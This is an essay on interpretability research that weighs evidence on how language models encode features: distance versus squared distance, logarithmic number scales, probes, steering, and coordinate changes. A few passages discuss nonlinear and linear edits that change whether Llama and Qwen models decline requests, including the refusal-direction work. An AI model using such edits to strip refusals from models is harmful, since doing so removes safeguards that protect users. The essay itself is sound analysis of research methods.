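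Removing the plane from the activation lowered accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model's addition therefore hardly depends on the plane. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and the model may encode a real carry elsewhere. But the same method could also use the presence of a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no algorithm for addition would do. The successful swaps are therefore very weak evidence for a carry.

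The parasite problem extends an earlier debate. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swaps can work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive, and called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that an edit isn't necessarily misleading just because it changes parts of the activation that later layers ignore. Both directions in a parasite feature can be active in normal use, so checking for inactive directions isn't enough to detect it.

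### What have nonlinear edits achieved?

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) presents a possible example. Kim trained a reversible nonlinear map to change whether Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B decline a request. The edited models scored 0.81 and 0.76 out of 1 for the intended change in behaviour, about as high as with established linear methods.

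The most useful control, a linear map trained the same way, scored only 0.01 and 0.07, so the nonlinearity mattered for this kind of edit. The effect was weak in early layers, strongest in the middle and weaker again in later layers. Kim takes this as a sign that the map can't produce the behaviour at just any layer, unlike the flexible maps that worked at every layer in Sutter and colleagues' equality task.

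Kim also argues that the nonlinear edit is more precise, because the total change to the activations was more than a hundred times smaller than with the linear methods. But the total was smaller because the nonlinear method edited only one activation per prompt, while the linear methods edited hundreds or tens of thousands. Individual edits in Llama were similar in size: 3.5 for the single nonlinear edit and about 3.2 on average for a method that adds a fixed vector at 572 places. Since linear edits at many places also work about as well, the result doesn't show that the models encode the behaviour only nonlinearly.

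The nonlinear map may have succeeded where the linear map failed because the model encodes the feature nonlinearly, or because the nonlinear map connects directions that the model itself doesn't connect. To tell these apart, researchers could train the same nonlinear map to control the same behaviour through an unrelated property of the prompt, such as its topic. If this worked equally well, the original success would be little evidence of how the model encodes the feature. Removing the coordinate that the map found would test whether the model relies on it in normal operation.

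Researchers can also reduce the risk by choosing the edit before they use any outputs, as in the Othello edits and Wurgaft and colleagues' curved steering. If an edit chosen this way succeeds, the success is harder to attribute to the edit alone.

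## When two descriptions fit, which is the right one?

Nanda and colleagues discuss a thought experiment, which they credit to Wattenberg, about a model that has learned a perfect account of the physical world. When the model computes the gravitational force between two objects, one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. We could say that the model encodes distance nonlinearly or that it encodes squared distance linearly. Newton's law divides by the square of the distance, so the square may be the more natural variable for the model. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

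An example with three distances shows how little a probe score helps in choosing between two descriptions that fit. The linear function of the neuron's activation n that best predicts distance is 0.86 + 0.245n.

| Distance | Neuron | Distance according to the readout | Distance after adding 3 to the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.06 | 3.46 |

A linear readout of distance has an R² of 0.98, although the neuron holds exactly the square of the distance. More data wouldn't help much to tell the two descriptions apart, since the R² is still 0.94 when distances are spread evenly between zero and any upper limit. Intervening on the neuron separates them better. If the neuron were linear in distance, adding 3 to its value would lengthen every distance by 0.73. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 actually increase by 1, 0.65 and 0.46, while the squared distance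 always rises by 3. The readout also fails on new inputs, converting a distance of 10 into about 25.

These tests refute the claim that the neuron is linear in distance, but they don't show whether it encodes distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. Because both descriptions mean n = d², they predict the same result for every experiment on the neuron, and choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit.

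### What do later layers read?

An obvious criterion is how the rest of the network uses the neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this criterion to features in general, arguing that a direction has its interpretation because training makes the model use it in ways that matter for prediction. If later layers take weighted sums of squared distances, then the network computes with the squared distance.

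For gravity, this criterion is less decisive than it seems. The force is proportional to 1/d², so a later layer has to compute a reciprocal whichever variable we name. A network could also work with logarithms, because multiplication and division then become weighted sums:

ln F = ln G + ln m₁ + ln m₂ − 2·ln d

Here F is the force, G is a constant, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Because ln d² = 2·ln d, a neuron that holds ln d is also linear in the logarithm of the squared distance, so there is no need to choose between the two descriptions.

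Other computations do suit one variable better than the other. A layer can check whether a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle by adding squares (9 + 16 = 25), but to find the length of a route with two legs, it has to add distances. A route with legs of 3 and 4 has length 7, and one with legs of 0 and 5 has length 5, but the squares add up to 25 in both cases, so no readout that weights the two squares equally can distinguish the routes.

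If one later part of a network uses d² to check triangles and another uses d to measure routes, the criterion gives two answers. The network could supply both variables by storing the pair (d, d²), which places the activations for different distances on a parabola and makes both linearly readable. If a researcher then changes only the first coordinate, from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the part that measures routes receives a distance of 2, while the part that checks triangles still receives a squared distance of 1, which implies a distance of 1. The network therefore has two variables, but they agree on every normal input, so an observer who never intervened would have no reason to count more than one.

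Some uses don't favour any scale. A network that only has to decide which of two distances is larger gets the same answer whether it compares the distances, their squares or their logarithms.

### The shortest description

We could instead prefer the description that is shortest overall, counting both how the network encodes a variable and how it uses it. Suppose the network receives the objects' positions as coordinates and must compute 1/d². It can add the squared differences between the coordinates and take the reciprocal of the sum. Describing this in terms of the distance d adds a square root and then a squaring that cancels it, so d² gives the shorter description. In Othello, "mine" and "yours" have a similar advantage over "black" and "white", because the rule for a legal move can be stated once instead of once for each player.

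Geiger and colleagues give a reason beyond convenience to prefer short descriptions. Networks and people both seem to learn and generalise in ways that favour compressed solutions, so the principles that make a description of a task short may also shape the network that learns it.

A preference for short descriptions also helps us make sense of errors. Suppose the neuron holds 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the first four distances but 24 for a distance of 5. We would naturally say that it encodes the square of the distance and gets one case wrong, which makes the computed force about 4% too large. But we could also say that it encodes a quantity equal to 24 at a distance of 5 and to the square everywhere else, in which case it makes no error. Geiger and colleagues point out that misrepresentation seems possible only if we prefer some descriptions to others that may fit more accurately.

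The weakness of this criterion is that a description's length depends on the vocabulary. Someone who has a word for distance but none for squared distance needs extra words to describe the neuron. Vocabulary matters less when a network uses a variable in more places, because one definition can serve them all. The criterion is therefore more reliable for a variable with many uses, such as the state of an Othello square, than for a single neuron with only one use.

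### Do language models store numbers on a logarithmic scale?

Researchers have disagreed in this way about how language models encode numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the models compress larger numbers, much as people are thought to do on a logarithmic mental number line. In the same year, Zhu and colleagues concluded from linear probes that the encoding is linear.

Cacioli (2026) argues in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that both findings are correct, because a smooth logarithmic curve is close enough to a straight line for probes to succeed. Cacioli measured how far apart the activations were for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. The activations for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as those for 90 and 100 if the scale is linear, and as far apart as those for 100 and 200 if it is logarithmic. The logarithmic scale fitted better in each of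 the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the Llama layers where it fitted best, its R² was 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear scale.

Cacioli also trained a probe for the logarithm of the number, and it fitted perfectly at every layer. This isn't evidence that the encoding is logarithmic, because the activations have 4,096 dimensions and there were only 26 numbers. A linear probe could generally fit the number, its square or any other list of 26 values just as well. We can compare how well different scales fit a single neuron's activation, but a probe that uses thousands of dimensions can succeed for all of them.

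Models' mistakes provide further evidence. Small random errors in a logarithmic code should make a model confuse numbers whose ratio is close to 1, whatever their size, while the same errors in a linear code should make it confuse numbers whose difference is small. On questions such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight, Llama's accuracy rose from 75% for ratios of 1.05 to 89% for ratios of 3. Ratios explained the answers of Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B better than differences did. But differences explained Mistral's answers better, even though the distances between its activations were just as logarithmic as Llama's.

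The intervention results also don't match the geometry. Cacioli shifted activations along the probe's direction and measured how much the model's choice between two quantities changed. At layer 5 of Llama, the change was about 4 times as large as for random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it was only 1.2 times as large. The contrast was much smaller in Mistral, where the corresponding ratios were 2.9 and 2.3. These effects are small, at most about 3 percentage points, and many other directions would have fitted the 26 numbers equally well. Later layers might also use numbers in a way that a shift along one direction can't influence.

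The criteria therefore conflict for numbers. Agreement across models and behaviour in two of the three models favour a logarithmic scale, but there is little evidence that the models use the layers where that scale is clearest. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds some support from a different task, finding that a linear method could decode the difference between two lengths from Qwen3-4B more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. But the difference has the same sign on both scales, so the correct answer to "which is longer?" doesn't depend on which scale the model uses.

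### Letting the probe choose the function

An ordinary probe can't discover that a neuron holds the square of a distance if researchers only ask it for the distance. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a probe that learns what to predict. Given a variable z and an activation h, it searches for the function f and the weights w and b that minimise the average of

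(f(z) − w·h − b)²

The function f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f(z) = 0 would be a perfect solution. A penalty keeps f smooth. After finding the best function, the probe repeatedly looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. For the distance neuron, the best function is the square, shifted and scaled to have the required mean and variance. For a network that stores (d, d²), the probe would find two functions, and every readable function of distance would be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

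Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. At every layer, the most readable function was very close to the year itself. Earlier researchers had chosen the year as their target without testing alternatives, so this result supports their choice. For places in the United States, however, the best function of location was more readable than either latitude or longitude.

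The probe also found other linearly readable functions of the year, which can be recombined by a rotation without changing what is readable. When Modell rotated the top five to make each one close to zero over most of the period, they roughly separated the decades. "The model encodes several smooth functions of time" and "the model approximately separates decades" are therefore two descriptions of the same five dimensions, and the data don't determine which functions to call the features.

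Modell then fitted a three-dimensional curve through the years at each layer and steered the model by adding the curve's vector for a chosen year. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect was greatest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had disappeared by layer 20, although the year was still readable there. So the model uses the curve in its earlier layers, but this doesn't show which axes are right.

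### Stating a claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to make such disputes testable by stating each claim for a particular model, layer, feature and data distribution. The feature f assigns a correct value f(x) to every input x. It is linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b for which

average error of W·h(x) + b as a prediction of f(x) ≤ ε

where researchers choose the measure of error and the tolerance ε in advance. This covers only whether a feature is readable. A claim that the model uses the feature must also specify an intervention and the change in output that it should produce.

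Suppose we measure the distance neuron's readout by its average squared error and set the tolerance at 0.01. On distances of 1, 2 and 3, the best linear readout of distance has an error of 0.014, so the claim that the neuron encodes distance linearly fails. On distances of 10, 11 and 12, the error is only 0.0005, so the same neuron counts as a linear encoding of distance for objects that are far apart. A linear readout of squared distance passes on both sets. As a claim about use, "adding 3 to the neuron increases the distance by 1" holds only when the distance starts at 1.

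The choice of data matters in practice too. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes for the logarithm of a number in Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 in one test and 0.51 in another. Researchers also need to define features carefully. Lee and colleagues note that one study of gender examined pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen", while another examined biased continuations of sentences about a nurse. Both features are called gender, but we can infer little about one from evidence that the other is linear.

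Their restatement removes the loophole that the word "some" leaves in the weak form of the hypothesis, but each result then covers very little. A physicist can accumulate evidence about a universe that stays the same, as Lee and colleagues put it, whereas new language models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied.

The restatement also doesn't help us choose which feature to test. If we test distance and squared distance separately, both pass when the tolerance is loose enough. This seems right, because the two claims are compatible.

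### Which changes of coordinates matter?

Yao and colleagues ask instead which changes to a network's activations change only how we describe the network. If we doubled one coordinate of the activations and halved the corresponding weights in the next layer, the network's outputs would stay the same. A claim about what the network computes should still be true after such a change.

The example below doubles the first coordinate, and shows why a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object.

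| | Original coordinates | First coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| activation h | (3, 4) | (6, 4) |
| steering vector v | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| probe weights w | (1, 1) | (½, 1) |
| probe score w·h | 7 | 7 |
| change in score from steering, w·v | 2 | 2 |
| angle between v and w | 0° | 37° |

The steering vector v is a difference between activations, so it stretches with them. The weights w must shrink to give the same score. Similarly, when a shop changes from metres to centimetres, a length of 2 becomes 200 and a price of 3 euros per metre becomes 0.03 euros per centimetre, so the bill is still 6 euros. In general, if every activation h becomes A·h for an invertible matrix A, then v becomes A·v and w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹·w.

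Probe weights and steering vectors are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for converting probe weights into a steering vector consistently in every coordinate system is the useless one that always gives zero. A useful conversion needs additional information, such as a way to measure lengths and angles. The way activations vary across the data can supply this information. Sadeghi and Becker used it in their experiments to correct a difference between averages, which produced a better probe.

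Garg and colleagues show that the vector representing a feature and the weights that read it can be almost at right angles. If both have lengths close to 1, they must be nearly equal. But whether that condition holds also depends on the coordinates, since a change like the one in the table alters the lengths.

Yao and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which changes their claim survives:

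| Changes that count as redescription | Claims that survive |
|---|---|
| any invertible linear map, plus a shift | a feature is linearly readable; two offsets are parallel; a feature occupies a plane |
| rotation and uniform scaling, plus a shift | all of the above; two directions are at right angles |
| rotation, plus a shift | all of the above; a steering vector has a certain length |

Researchers can't always choose which changes of coordinates to treat as harmless, because the architecture may already allow some without affecting the model's output. For example, attention scores are dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key leaves all the scores the same. But it moves two perpendicular keys, (1, 1) and (1, −1), to (½, 1) and (½, −1), which are 127° apart. The angle between the keys is therefore not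 a property of what the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles measured there.

Researchers can also make several claims without noticing. Yao and colleagues cite as an example a well-known experiment by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. Arditi's team added a vector to activations, where its length matters, and also removed its direction from them, where its length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, and the team reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that the combined conclusion is stronger than either result supports.

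The angles in a trained model's weights are facts about a real object. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that such facts concern only that set of weights and the training that produced it. To generalise, one has to show that the same geometry appears in other training runs. Comparisons between layers need care for the same reason. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's board probes have similar directions in different layers, but this comparison makes sense only if the layers share coordinates. That assumption is reasonable in the residual stream, which all layers share.

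Agreement of this kind is good evidence that an encoding isn't an accident of one training run. But it doesn't show which of two descriptions of the encoding is right. If a hundred trained networks all had a neuron equal to d², we could still describe that neuron in terms of either distance or its square.

The framework can help with the distance neuron if we extend it from activations to features. Changing from metres to miles multiplies every distance by a constant, which changes only the description. If we allow only changes of unit or starting point, distance and squared distance are different features, and the neuron is linear only in squared distance. If we allow every invertible function, they are the same feature, but then any invertible encoding of a number counts as linear and the word loses its meaning. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps has a similar consequence for activations.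 We can therefore call an encoding linear only relative to a scale for the feature. The familiar scale for distance comes from physics and everyday measurement, not from the network.

### Are features the right units?

All of these criteria apply only if the network has a variable to describe. In a 2024 essay, Smith questions the assumption that features are the basic units of a network's computation and that a complete list of them would explain the model.

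A longer list of features can be a worse explanation. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with one feature for colour and one for shape, each with three possible values. A method that searches for directions could find six, one for each colour and each shape. If allowed more directions, it could instead find nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both lists describe the activations, but the list of nine doesn't show that colour and shape vary separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the lists would have 20 and 100 entries. Researchers can also use the shorter list to predict the activation for a combination they have never tested.

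Identifying a feature doesn't explain how the model computes it. If we say that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still have to explain, for example, whether that feature responds only to the letters or also depends on the grammar. Smith argues that a feature gets its meaning from its use in the network, so the same direction may play different roles in different circuits. Some variables might have no meaning outside the computation, like a loop counter in a program.

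Knowledge other than the rule for a knight's move may lack a feature too. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. When it prefers a move because of a long search, it may have no internal variable that contains the reason. Similarly, a network could compute gravity with thousands of neurons that each handle a small range of positions. It would give the right forces, but there might be no good answer to whether it encodes distance or squared distance.

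These arguments are a reason not to assume that every correct prediction depends on a feature, but they don't cast doubt on the features researchers have already found and tested.

### Is there a fact about the encoding?

A realist would say that one description is right, and that which one depends on what the network does. Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions, summarised by Harding in 2023, for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Whether a state meets these conditions doesn't depend on an observer's interests.

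But these conditions can't distinguish distance from its square. Distances are never negative, so anything that carries information about one carries the same information about the other. A network that uses or misrepresents one therefore also uses or misrepresents the other. A realist has to add a condition on how the network uses the information, such as that later layers take weighted sums of the squares. Whether they do is also a fact about the network, and experiments can test it.

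The argument for giving the interpreter a role is that several descriptions may fit how the model uses a representation, and people want different things from an explanation. Geiger and colleagues hold that claims about representation are tied to explanatory aims. Steering a model along one direction requires a variable in which equal steps have equal effects, but a person comparing the model with a map may prefer distance, even if recovering it takes a square root.

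Sometimes there are reasons to prefer one description, so Nanda and colleagues' phrase about the eye of the beholder goes too far if it means that any choice is as good as another. Othello is symmetric between the players, and the network has neurons that detect patterns of discs. Both are reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours", regardless of what anyone expected. If one part of a network adds distances and another adds squares, there is no comparable reason to prefer a single variable. A researcher can still report the encoding, n = d², and what each part computes from it. Calling this a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of its square is then a choice of wording that doesn't change what an experiment would find.
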